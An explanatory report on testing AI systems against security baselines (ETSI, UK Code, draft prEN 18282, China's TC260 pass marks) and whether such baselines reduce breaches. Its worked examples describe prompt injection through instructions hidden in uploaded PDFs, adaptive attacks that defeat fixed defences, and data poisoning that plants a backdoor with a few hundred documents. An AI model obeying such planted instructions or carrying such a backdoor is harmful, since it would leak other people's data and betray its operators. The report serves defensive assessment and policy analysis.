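The device standard also has a vaguer provision, which requires devices to make it impracticable to guess a password by trying many over a network, unless their hardware is too limited. The standard doesn't define "impracticable" with a number, but a tester can calculate the chance of a correct guess. If a camera has a random six-digit code and locks permanently after five wrong guesses, an attacker has a chance of 5 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 200,000. The tester can calculate this because the possible codes can be counted, whereas nobody can count the possible sentences that might mislead a chatbot or say in advance which of them will work.

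### What the baseline requires of testing

The baseline has eight provisions that deal directly with testing AI models and systems:

| Provision | Who | Verb | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.5-1 | Developers | shall | Test everything they release, as part of a security assessment |
| 5.2.5-2 | System Operators | shall | Test before deployment, with the Developers' support |
| 5.2.5-2.1 | Both | should | Use independent security testers with relevant skills |
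| 5.2.5-3 | Developers | should | Share their findings with System Operators |
| 5.2.5-4 | Developers | should | Check whether outputs let others reverse engineer the model or its training data |
| 5.2.5-4.1 | Developers | should | Check whether outputs give others unintended influence over the system |
| 5.2.3-3 | Both | shall | Re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use |
| 5.4.1-2 | Developers | should | Treat a major update as a new version and test it again |

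None of these provisions requires the system to pass. Under 5.2.5-1, models and systems must "have been tested". A Developer can find that half of all attacks succeed, release the chatbot anyway, and still meet that provision. Other provisions require the Developer to manage the risk and warn System Operators about threats it can't resolve. But the warning doesn't have to include the attack success rate, and sharing the test findings is only recommended.

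The System Operator's test may not reveal the problem either. Provision 5.2.5-2 requires "testing prior to the system being deployed" but doesn't specify security testing, so a council could arguably comply by checking only that the chatbot gives correct opening hours and can handle 500 visitors at once. In the guide, ETSI also suggests testing the chatbot against common attacks from OWASP's list and running the tests automatically whenever the software changes.

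ETSI interprets the duty to re-run evaluations loosely for the chatbot, letting the organisation "consult external evaluations" of the provider's model instead of testing it. This saves a small shop a lot of work, and a published benchmark may well be better than anything the shop could produce. But the benchmark covers only the model, so it doesn't show what happens once the shop adds its own instructions, order database and permission to issue refunds.

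It is also unclear whether Developers must retest after an update. ETSI recommends retesting after a major update, but 5.2.5-1 requires testing of all models and systems that Developers release. A strict assessor could reasonably treat an updated model as a new release and require a test. A Developer could reply that ETSI would not have written a separate recommendation if the requirement already covered updates. ETSI also doesn't define "major". Replacing the language model surely counts, but adding a sentence to the chatbot's standing instructions might not, even if that sentence lets the chatbot email documents to strangers.

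Independent testers matter because people are poor at finding holes in their own work. A developer who built a filter for white text will remember to test white text, but may not think to test for instructions in a photograph's caption. ETSI suggests accredited outside penetration testers for the chatbot, and for the model provider it adds a reputable "red team", a group that attacks the model to find its weaknesses.

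ETSI gives plenty of advice on what to attack. For the provider's model, the list includes jailbreaks, extraction and memorised training data. ETSI also refers testers to its separate 32-page report, *Security Testing of AI* (2024). Another ETSI report, TR 103 910, provides metrics for the correctness, robustness, fairness and security of machine-learning systems, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems*. To decide whether a system passes, a tester also needs a threshold for each metric, such as the maximum share of attacks that may succeed, but the baseline doesn't set one.

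### Two sample tests

The missing threshold matters much more for some provisions than for others. Here is how a tester might adapt the device method to two requirements, using the council's planning chatbot:

| Part of the test | 5.2.2-4: publish a vulnerability disclosure policy | 5.1.2-2: withstand adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The company submits | The policy's web address and a record of past reports | A list of threats and defences, and a copy of the chatbot for testing |
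| Conceptual test | Does the policy explain where to send a report and what happens next? | Is there a defence against each threat? |
| Functional test | Open the page without logging in, then send a report | Upload 300 PDFs with hidden instructions to reveal another applicant's phone number |
| Pass | The page is public, and staff handle the report as the policy promises | At most ___ of the 300 attacks succeed |

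Testing the disclosure policy takes some judgement, because the provision requires the policy to be "clear and accessible". Still, most assessors would reach the same verdict on most policies. The baseline doesn't set a deadline for replying to reports, so an assessor can only hold the company to its own deadline.

The test of the chatbot has a blank where the pass mark should be. Suppose 3 of the 300 attacks succeed, a rate of 1%. Three reasonable rules then give different verdicts:

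- If the rule allows a measured success rate of up to 2%, the chatbot passes.
- If the tester has to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2%, it fails. Three successes in 300 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.6%.
- If the rule allows no successes at all, it fails.

The tester also has to decide what counts as a successful attack. If the chatbot obeys the hidden instruction and tries to open the neighbour's file, but the file system refuses, the model has failed even though nobody's phone number has leaked. Another decision is how much the imagined attacker knows about the defences. If ETSI leaves these choices to each assessor, a supplier can look for an assessor whose choices suit it.

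A 1% attack success rate may be tolerable for a chatbot that can only recommend recipes but is far too high for one that can open medical records. A test specification could therefore set different pass marks depending on how much harm an attack could do.

For the council's chatbot, the tester could get more useful information from testing provision 5.1.2-6, on permissions. While the chatbot is meant to be serving the landowner, the tester uses the chatbot's own account to request the neighbour's file directly from the file system. If the file system denies the request, a hidden instruction can't get the file by that route, whatever its wording. The result doesn't depend on the tester's skill at writing attacks, and the tester can repeat the request for every kind of file in a few hours. The test doesn't cover misleading summaries, which need no extra permissions.

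### What 300 failed attacks prove

If instead none of the 300 attacks succeeds, a small share of attacks could still succeed in general, so the supplier can't conclude from this result that the chatbot resists all attacks.

If each attack independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in 300 attempts is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. When p is 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So if attacks on a chatbot truly succeed more than 1% of the time, the chatbot has less than a 5% chance of resisting all 300. If no attack succeeds, the tester can conclude at the 95% confidence level that the true success rate is no higher than about 1%.

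For any number of attacks n with no successes, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3 divided by n:

| Attacks tested, none successful | Upper limit on the success rate (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 1% |

The last column gives the worst case that the test can't rule out. The true rate may be much lower, or zero. To be confident that an attacker with 100 attempts has at most a 1% chance of success, a council needs about 30,000 clean tests, not 300. A text chatbot can be tested that many times if the testing is automated, but not if a person has to judge every answer.

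These figures also assume that the attacks are independent. Suppose the tester wrote ten hidden instructions and put each into 30 different PDFs. If each instruction works either in every PDF or in none, the tester has in effect run only ten tests, and the upper limit on the share of such instructions that work rises from 1% to 26%. Readers can't tell this from a test report that gives only the total of 300.

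Adaptive attackers cause a more serious problem. The calculation estimates how often an attack would succeed if a landowner picked it at random from the same collection as the tester's. A real landowner can see that one wording failed and try another, or copy a new method that appeared after the test. Nasr and colleagues showed that a defence can stop nearly all attacks from a fixed list and almost none from an attacker who adapts to it. Running 30,000 attacks from the old list would make the estimate for that list more precise, but the council would learn very little about the new method.

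Suppliers can widen the gap without intending to cheat. If testers always use the same public list of attacks, developers will train their filters on that list. The attack success rate then falls from year to year, even if the chatbot is no harder to attack for someone who ignores the list.

A better test lets the tester adapt as well. The report could state what the testers knew, how long they worked and how many attempts they needed, for example that two specialists who knew all the defences got a phone number after six days and 1,400 attempts. A buyer can compare that effort with what a landowner might spend to get permission for twelve flats. Finding nothing in ten days is encouraging, but it doesn't give an upper limit on the success rate, because a more skilled team might have succeeded on the second day.

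The simple calculation is still useful when nobody is trying to make the system fail. If the council wants to know how often the chatbot reveals a phone number by mistake in ordinary conversations, it can check a random sample of them, because residents who ask about garden sheds don't adjust their questions to defeat the test.

### Continuous auditing

Test results also go out of date. If a certifier tests the chatbot on 1 March and the model provider replaces the model on 10 March, the certificate on the council's website will not show the change.

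ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, published January 2026) replaces the occasional audit with automatic measurements that run throughout a system's life. It comes from ETSI's committee on testing methods, not the one that wrote the baseline. A company can use it with any set of requirements from which it can derive something measurable, which could include parts of the baseline.

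The company first collects the requirements that apply to its system. It then chooses the qualities to assess, such as privacy, and identifies the risks to each. It turns those risks into requirements, each with a metric, a threshold and a measurement method. Software then gathers evidence, compares it with the thresholds and updates the system's conformity status. A new round can start on a schedule, after an update, or when something suspicious happens, such as a sudden change in the data.

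ETSI illustrates the method with an assistant that summarises customers' support tickets and drafts replies. The company is worried that names, email addresses or phone numbers will end up in the summaries or logs. Every week, and whenever it installs a new version, the company scans the summaries and logs with a model that recognises names and a program that looks for patterns such as phone numbers. In the sample report, the scan finds personal data in 0.3% of the items, which is below the 0.5% threshold, and the system gets the status "conformant".

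This is far more specific than anything in the baseline, and a reader can see exactly what the company measured. It also shows that a test can be looser than the requirement it checks. The requirement in the example is "No clear-text PII in answers or logs" (PII is personally identifiable information). Read literally, that allows no leaks, but the threshold allows one item in 200 (0.5%). ETSI justifies this partly on the grounds that scanners raise false alarms. But if the company handles 100,000 items in the period, a rate of 0.3% means the scanner found personal data in 300 of them, and the report still says that the system conforms.

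The scanner can also miss leaks. If it finds only half of them and raises no false alarms, the true rate is 0.6%, above the threshold. The sample report also doesn't state how many items were tested. Three leaks in 1,000 items would be compatible with a true rate of almost 0.8%, so the company couldn't be confident that it had met its own limit. Thirty leaks in 10,000 items would be a much more convincing pass, because the upper limit would be about 0.4%.

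Most importantly for security, the scan measures ordinary use. If an attacker gets the assistant to reveal one chosen customer's phone number, the count rises by one item and the rate would remain at 0.3%.

The company under audit also makes most of the important decisions, including how to define the scope, the metrics and the criteria. An outside auditor checks or accepts these choices "where applicable", and in a self-assessment the company is its own auditor. The company can also accept a risk, which excludes it from the assessment. The baseline gives System Operators the same freedom when they choose controls, but here it affects the test as well. For example, a company could accept the risk of hidden instructions in PDFs, measure everything else every hour and report an unbroken record of conformity.

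Under the specification, the company must document its metrics and thresholds, and stakeholders should review them before the audits start. A customer who gets that document can object to the 0.5%. But ETSI assigns test protocols and results to assessment bodies, while the organisation operating the system gets monitoring dashboards and alerts, which may not explain how the threshold was chosen. The council should ask for the full specification before it signs a contract.

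Continuous auditing is most useful for detecting gradual change, which an annual audit could miss for months. In ETSI's other example, a model predicts an online shop's sales, and the software compares recent data with the training data every day. The measured difference reaches 0.27, above the limit of 0.20, so the status changes to "non-conformant (temporary)" and the company gets eight days to retrain the model.

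ETSI envisages a "living certificate", which a certification body could renew or revoke automatically as new evidence arrives. This would solve the problem of the model that changes on 10 March, provided that the automatic checks test for the right things. These checks could repeat a fixed set of attacks after every update and detect if an old attack starts working again. They can't replace people who look for new attacks, although automated attackers may take over more of that work.

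ETSI reported that keynote speakers at a 2026 software testing conference described regulatory compliance as only a baseline and called for testable indicators for each use of AI.

### China's pass marks

China chose fixed numbers. In February 2024, its national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which sets minimum samples and pass marks. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document includes these tests:

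| What testers check | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed in that sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable | 160 |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% | 15 |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% | 15 |

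The Chinese document sets the number of unacceptable answers that is too many, so assessors can disagree about whether a particular answer is acceptable but not about the limit. A small company also knows what it has to achieve before it pays for a test. In these respects the document is much more practical than provision 5.1.2-2.

However, the marks mostly measure whether a model's content is acceptable. The document's list of unacceptable material starts with violations of "core socialist values" and also covers discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and infringements of other people's rights. A model can score well by giving approved answers to direct questions and still follow an instruction hidden in a PDF. The document contains some security requirements, for example on the supply chain, but these four pass marks don't measure resistance to attack.

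Training data can pass the test and still contain enough poisoned documents to plant a backdoor. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 were enough for a model trained on the equivalent of about 155 million documents of the same length. A random sample of 4,000 documents from that collection has less than a 1% chance of including even one poisoned document. If it did include one, the data would still pass, because the test allows 160 bad items.

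The pass marks are also lenient for a security test. A model that answers 5% of the questions it should refuse can pass, yet someone who asks it 20 such questions has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer, if the results are independent. That risk may be acceptable when the harm is an offensive remark, but it would not be for a chatbot that can open other people's files.

The last row of the table would nevertheless be a useful addition to any European test. A chatbot that refuses every request will never leak a phone number, and it would pass any test that counts only successful attacks. TC260 also limits how many legitimate questions a model may refuse, so a supplier can't pass with such a chatbot. A test of the council's chatbot could include a similar check by mixing 300 genuine planning applications with the 300 malicious ones and counting how many of the genuine ones the chatbot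 handles correctly.

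## Who is bound by the baseline, who follows it, and whether such baselines reduce breaches

British and European companies don't have to take any of these tests, because the UK Code and the ETSI baseline are both voluntary. A company may still have to meet similar requirements if a customer writes them into a contract, or if its system counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act.

### Why neither document binds a company

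Some respondents to DSIT's consultation asked for compulsory requirements, but in January 2025 the UK government kept the Code voluntary because of "the scale of support for DSIT's approach".

That support is weak evidence that respondents opposed a law. DSIT asked whether they agreed with a voluntary code followed by a global standard, not whether they wanted the requirements to stay voluntary. Someone who wanted a standard first and a law afterwards could have answered yes. Separately from the Code, the government promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems", but these would not have covered a council's chatbot or a bank's fraud model.

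The September 2026 deadline for national adoption of the European standard did not bind companies either. Slovenia published its version of ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) on 6 January 2026, and Serbia, which is outside the EU, published a version identical to ETSI's on 31 March. A Slovenian company could ignore the new national standard without breaking the law. The main benefit of national adoption is that companies selling in several countries don't face a different list in each.

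### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity. They must resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, they must have measures against data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components, evasion, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

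The Act has two main groups of high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Among the ETSI guide's examples, the chatbot for hiring staff is the clearest candidate for high-risk status. A shop's chatbot is unlikely to qualify, and the Act explicitly excludes fraud detection from its high-risk category for credit scoring. The council's planning chatbot probably falls outside too. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, gives tools that assess applications for public permits as an example of AI that is not high-risk. Article 15 would therefore not apply to most of the systems in the guide.

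A company can choose how to show that it complies with Article 15, but following a harmonised standard makes this easier. If a system meets a standard that the Commission has cited in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this moves the burden of proof to the authorities.

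If a regulator doubts that a CV-screening tool can resist hidden instructions, the company selling it has to explain why its defences are adequate, unless it can show that it followed a harmonised standard. In that case, the regulator has to prove that the tool is inadequate anyway, for example by demonstrating an attack.

The ETSI baseline does not appear to have this status. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the other two recognised European standards organisations, for AI Act standards, including one on cybersecurity. In Estonia's catalogue, the entry for the ETSI baseline lists no directive or regulation. The Commission has cited a different standard, EN 18286 on quality management, with effect from 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

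In May 2026 ETSI described its baseline as "positioned to support" the Act's cybersecurity provisions, and has published a report mapping the baseline to the Act. A company can use the baseline to organise its work and as part of its evidence, but following it does not shift the burden of proof.

### The standard that may get legal force

CEN and CENELEC are preparing their own standard for Article 15, with the number prEN 18282 ("pr" marks a draft). The May 2026 text, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), differs from the ETSI baseline in several ways:

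| | ETSI baseline | Draft prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI systems in general | High-risk AI systems; others can use it too |
| Ordinary IT security | Included | Left to other standards |
| Arrangement | By phase of the system's life | Mostly by type of attack |
| Testing | Required, with the method left to another document | A clause on testing, including what the attacker knows and when a system passes |
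| Departures | No duty to give reasons for ignoring a recommendation | Alternative measures allowed where a technique is not reasonably attainable, with a written justification |
| Effect under the AI Act | None of its own | Presumption of conformity, if the Commission cites the final version |

The arrangement by attack would let a company worried about data poisoning turn to one clause instead of searching the whole ETSI guide. There it would find measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve poisoning, and to limit the damage. But the draft would not replace the whole baseline, because a company that followed only the draft could still have unpatched servers and shared passwords.

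The draft also covers the attacker's knowledge and the criteria for passing a test, both of which the baseline leaves open. It is unlikely to settle the pass criteria in detail, since its clause on them takes up less than a page. CEN-CENELEC also warn that the draft "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks". This is realistic, and it means that attacks could still succeed against a system with a presumption of conformity.

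The public comment period ends on 15 July 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announces that key AI Act standards can skip the usual second vote if the first is positive, so the next steps could be quick. The Commission then has to check the final text against the law before citing it.

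### When the duty starts

Article 15 was originally due to apply to the uses in Annex III from August 2026. The European Union postponed it in July 2026, partly because the standards were late:

| High-risk system | Example | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive use listed in Annex III | A tool that screens CVs | 2 December 2027 |
| Product covered by Annex I | AI that is part of a medical device | 2 August 2028 |

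Systems already on the market get a grace period that can last much longer. If a CV-screening tool first goes on sale in November 2027, the supplier can keep selling it to private employers after December without meeting the new requirements, while a competitor whose tool goes on sale in January 2028 has to comply from the start. The older tool loses its exemption if its design changes significantly, which gives its supplier a reason to put off major changes, possibly including ones that would make the tool safer.

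The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, such as software and connected devices. If a high-risk AI system meets those requirements, the European Union also treats it as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. A company that already needs this declaration might therefore have little legal reason to add a voluntary AI baseline.

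The AI Act places a separate cybersecurity duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and ETSI's model provider could be one of them. These providers can rely on a code of practice to show compliance, but the European Union notes that such codes do not give a presumption of conformity.

### How a contract can make the baseline binding

Any customer can make the baseline binding on a supplier by putting it in a contract. If the council's contract requires the chatbot supplier to meet ETSI EN 304 223 and the supplier keeps no logs, the council can demand a fix or claim compensation without involving a regulator. The contract should name the edition so that both sides know which text applies if ETSI revises the standard.

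A contract can also be stricter than the standard. The council could require what the standard only recommends, such as independent testers and a new test after every major update. It could set a maximum attack success rate, which ETSI does not specify, and require the supplier to report successful attacks on other customers' chatbots.

ETSI encourages such contracts only weakly, through the recommendation in provision 5.1.2-7. Bargaining power also limits them, because a small shop that buys access to a large provider's model has to accept the provider's standard terms or go elsewhere.

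Most businesses don't examine their suppliers' security at all. In DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 15% of British businesses reported reviewing the risks from their immediate suppliers, and 6% looked further down the supply chain. The share rises with size:

| Size of business | Reviews immediate suppliers |
|---|---|
| Micro | 12% |
| Small | 22% |
| Medium | 30% |
| Large | 48% |

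A few demanding customers can still have a wide effect. If one hospital makes a chatbot supplier publish a policy for vulnerability reports, the supplier's other customers benefit too. They don't benefit if the hospital negotiates tighter permissions for its own chatbot, because permissions depend on how each customer connects the chatbot to its files.

The British government already uses purchasing to spread an older baseline, Cyber Essentials, a certificate for five basic security controls. Since 2014 it has required the certificate for some central government contracts. The technology news site DIGIT reported that ministers have also written to business leaders, asking large companies to build Cyber Essentials into their supply chains. Ministers could do the same for the UK Code, but a council or hospital would then need a quick way to check a supplier's claim to follow it, as it can with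 Cyber Essentials by asking for the certificate.

### How the code for consumer devices became law

Britain has already turned part of a voluntary security code into law through the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act. The code contained 13 guidelines and was the basis for the standard ETSI published for consumer devices before Parliament passed the Act.

| Step | Consumer devices | AI |
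|---|---|---|
| British voluntary code | October 2018 | January 2025 |
| ETSI technical specification | February 2019 | April 2025 |
| European standard | June 2020 | December 2025 |
| Act of Parliament | December 2022 | None so far |
| Duties in force | April 2024 | None so far |

The AI code became a European standard in 11 months, while the device code took 20. But it took five and a half years to get from the device code to legal duties, and at that pace AI duties would come into force around mid-2030.

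The market changed slowly while the code was voluntary. The IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, found that in 2018 about a tenth of device manufacturers gave security researchers a way to report vulnerabilities, which is one of the code's first three guidelines. By 2022 the share was just over a quarter. Some of the increase may have come from manufacturers preparing for the law, so the figures don't isolate the code's effect.

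The law contains three duties, based on three of the code's 13 guidelines. Manufacturers may not use the same default password on every device, must explain how to report security problems, and must state how long a product will receive security updates. An inspector can check each of these without judging whether a device is secure overall.

If Parliament treated the AI baseline in the same way, it would probably choose provisions such as 5.2.2-4, on publishing a vulnerability disclosure policy. Publishing hashes would be another easy choice. The requirement to withstand adversarial attacks would be a poor choice until ETSI or the government defined a test, because companies could not tell whether they were breaking the law.

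A law for AI would also have to assign duties differently. The device law places most of the duties for a camera on its manufacturer, but a chatbot may involve a model provider, a contractor and a council, any of whom can introduce a weakness. The hosted chatbot also isn't a physical device, so Parliament could not simply add it to the list of products in the existing Act. Parliament would need to define the responsible companies, appoint a regulator with the skills to test AI, and decide what to do about open-access developers who can't update the copies other people run.

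### British plans in late 2026

The British government moved towards binding rules on AI security in autumn 2026, mainly through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which concerns essential services such as energy and health care. It apparently did not do so by making the Code compulsory. In August, Woollacott (2026) reported in *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience* that the government was considering banning these services from buying from risky vendors. Such a ban would depend on who the vendor is and need not involve any baseline.

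On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government could not "rely solely on the companies developing these technologies" to manage the risks. He also promised to consider how the Bill could better protect essential services (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). A week later the government tabled an amendment meant to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation will set out the details after consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

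*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical comment piece, argues that the new clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If that reading is right, the government could obtain independent test results, which the baseline doesn't require, and could test companies that have never claimed to follow it.

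A change in liability could affect more companies. In the October budget, the UK government promised to consult in 2027 on insecure technology and on who should be liable for breaches (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*). Martin calls this a potential landmark for a country that has relied on voluntary codes. The government had not yet said whether it wanted a right to sue, legal duties for vendors, or both.

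The baseline lets a company ignore its customers' losses when it chooses controls, and liability would address this weakness. A retailer that had to cover its customers' losses might buy a control it had rejected because most of the savings would go to them. Courts might then look at the UK Code or the ETSI baseline to decide whether a company had taken reasonable care, which would give companies a reason to follow them even without a specific duty to do so.

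### How many organisations follow it

In DSIT's breaches survey, 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of these, 24% reported having security practices or processes to manage the risks from using AI, which is about 7% of all businesses. The figures for charities were similar, at 25% and 27%, or about 7% of all charities.

These figures do not measure conformity with the baseline. A firm could truthfully answer yes if its only practice was a rule against pasting customers' details into a public chatbot. The group also includes firms that were only considering AI and might have had no system to protect yet. The survey ran from August to December 2025, so nearly all the answers came before ETSI published the European standard, although the UK Code had been available since January.

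Three quarters of the businesses that were using or considering AI did not report even a minimal practice. Few of them are likely to have had the controls the baseline requires, such as an inventory of AI assets and a tested recovery plan.

It is harder to find out which companies follow the baseline. In its May 2026 article, ETSI encourages organisations worldwide to adopt the standard and lists the governments, experts and standards bodies that helped develop it, but does not name a company that uses it. A supplier may also follow most of the provisions without saying so, because an announcement would invite questions from customers and currently brings no legal advantage.

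In the DSIT survey, 24% of businesses reported controls in all five areas of Cyber Essentials, but only 5% held the certificate and only 17% recognised the scheme's name. At least 7% must therefore have reported all five controls without recognising the name, presumably because an IT supplier installed them or because the controls are ordinary good practice. Counting certificates would greatly understate how many firms have the controls, but assuming that every firm with the controls adopted them because of the scheme would exaggerate its influence.

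Between two consecutive surveys, the share of large businesses with a Cyber Essentials certificate rose from 21% to 35%, and the share of small ones from 5% to 12%. Cyber Essentials has existed since 2014, is required for some government contracts, and is much shorter than the ETSI baseline. The ETSI baseline is voluntary and has 72 provisions, so it is unlikely to spread faster without similar pressure.

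### Whether Cyber Essentials prevents breaches

The five controls in Cyber Essentials are firewalls, secure settings, security updates, control of user accounts, and protection against malware. *Basic Cyber Hygiene: Does It Work?* (Such, Ciholas et al., 2019) examined 200 known vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet with widely available tools, and concluded that these controls would fully or partly mitigate nearly all of them.

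This is good evidence that the controls work against common attacks when a firm applies them properly. It doesn't measure how often certified firms suffer breaches, since a firm can pass an assessment and later fall behind with updates. It also doesn't transfer easily to attacks on AI, because prompt injection, unlike most known software vulnerabilities, can't be fully fixed with a patch.

The British government often cites the figure that organisations with Cyber Essentials make 92% fewer insurance claims. Claims are a useful measure because they involve real losses, but firms choose whether to get the certificate, and those that do are probably more careful in other ways.

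Such selection can produce a large difference even if the certificate has no effect. Suppose careful firms make 2 claims per 1,000 each year and careless firms make 20. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 10% of the others are, the result is:

| | Certified firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Share that is careful | 90% | 10% |
| Claims per 1,000 firms | 3.8 | 18.2 |

In this example, the certified firms make 79% fewer claims even though the certificate prevented none. The example rests on an extreme assumption and still falls short of 92%, so the real controls probably do prevent some claims, but the raw comparison can't show how many.

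Selection can also hide a benefit. Larger firms are more likely to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate and also more likely to report breaches. In DSIT's survey, 69% of large businesses and 46% of small ones had identified a breach or attack in the past year. In a group of 1,000 large and 1,000 small firms, with 35% of the large and 12% of the small ones certified, 63% of the certified firms and 56% of the others would report a breach or attack even if the certificate had no effect. Someone who compared only those two rates might conclude that certification makes firms less secure.

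Better monitoring adds to this problem, because the survey counts only breaches and attacks that firms notice and are willing to report. A company that starts reading its logs may report more incidents even if it suffers fewer.

An experiment could avoid much of this. The government could offer free certification help to a random half of a group of small firms and compare losses in the two halves a year later. In the survey, about 3% of businesses suffered a cyber crime other than phishing. If certification halved that rate, a trial with roughly 1,500 firms in each half would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial of that size would be expensive but feasible.

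### What is known about baselines for AI

The evidence for AI controls comes mostly from laboratory tests, such as experiments on filters and permissions for chatbots. These measure how often an attack works against a particular defence. They can't establish how many companies suffer fewer breaches after adopting a whole baseline, because most will choose weaker or stronger versions of each control and apply them with varying care.

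DSIT's survey could not easily show whether AI security practices reduce breaches. In a sample of 2,000 businesses, about 150 would have security practices for AI and 470 would be using or considering AI without any. With so few firms, a comparison of the two groups' breach rates would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Most of the reported incidents would also have little to do with AI systems, since 43% of all businesses had experienced a breach or attack and 38% had experienced phishing. Only four or five of the 150 firms would have suffered a cyber crime other than phishing.

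Successful attacks on companies' own AI systems are probably rarer still. If 0.3% of firms suffered one each year and a baseline halved that rate, an experiment would need about 15,600 firms in each group to detect the difference. Studying near misses would be cheaper. If companies agreed on what to count, they could report how many planted instructions reached their chatbots and what the chatbots did next. The incident information that the British government wants to collect through its Bill could help.

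The evidence is better for the parts of the baseline that are ordinary security. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the agency found these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. This fits the NCSC's earlier forecast, in its assessment of the threat up to 2027, that AI tools would increase the number of attacks on systems without the latest security updates.

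The NCSC's opinion is an expert judgement based on the attacks it knew about, and undetected attacks may have been more sophisticated. It also concerns attacks that use AI, not attacks on AI systems. Installing updates and keeping an inventory, both of which the ETSI baseline covers, help against a criminal who uses a language model to find an unpatched server. But updating the server would not stop the same criminal from attacking the council's chatbot with an instruction hidden in a PDF. Still, only 24% of businesses report having the five Cyber Essentials controls, so the ordinary provisions are probably the best place for many firms to start.
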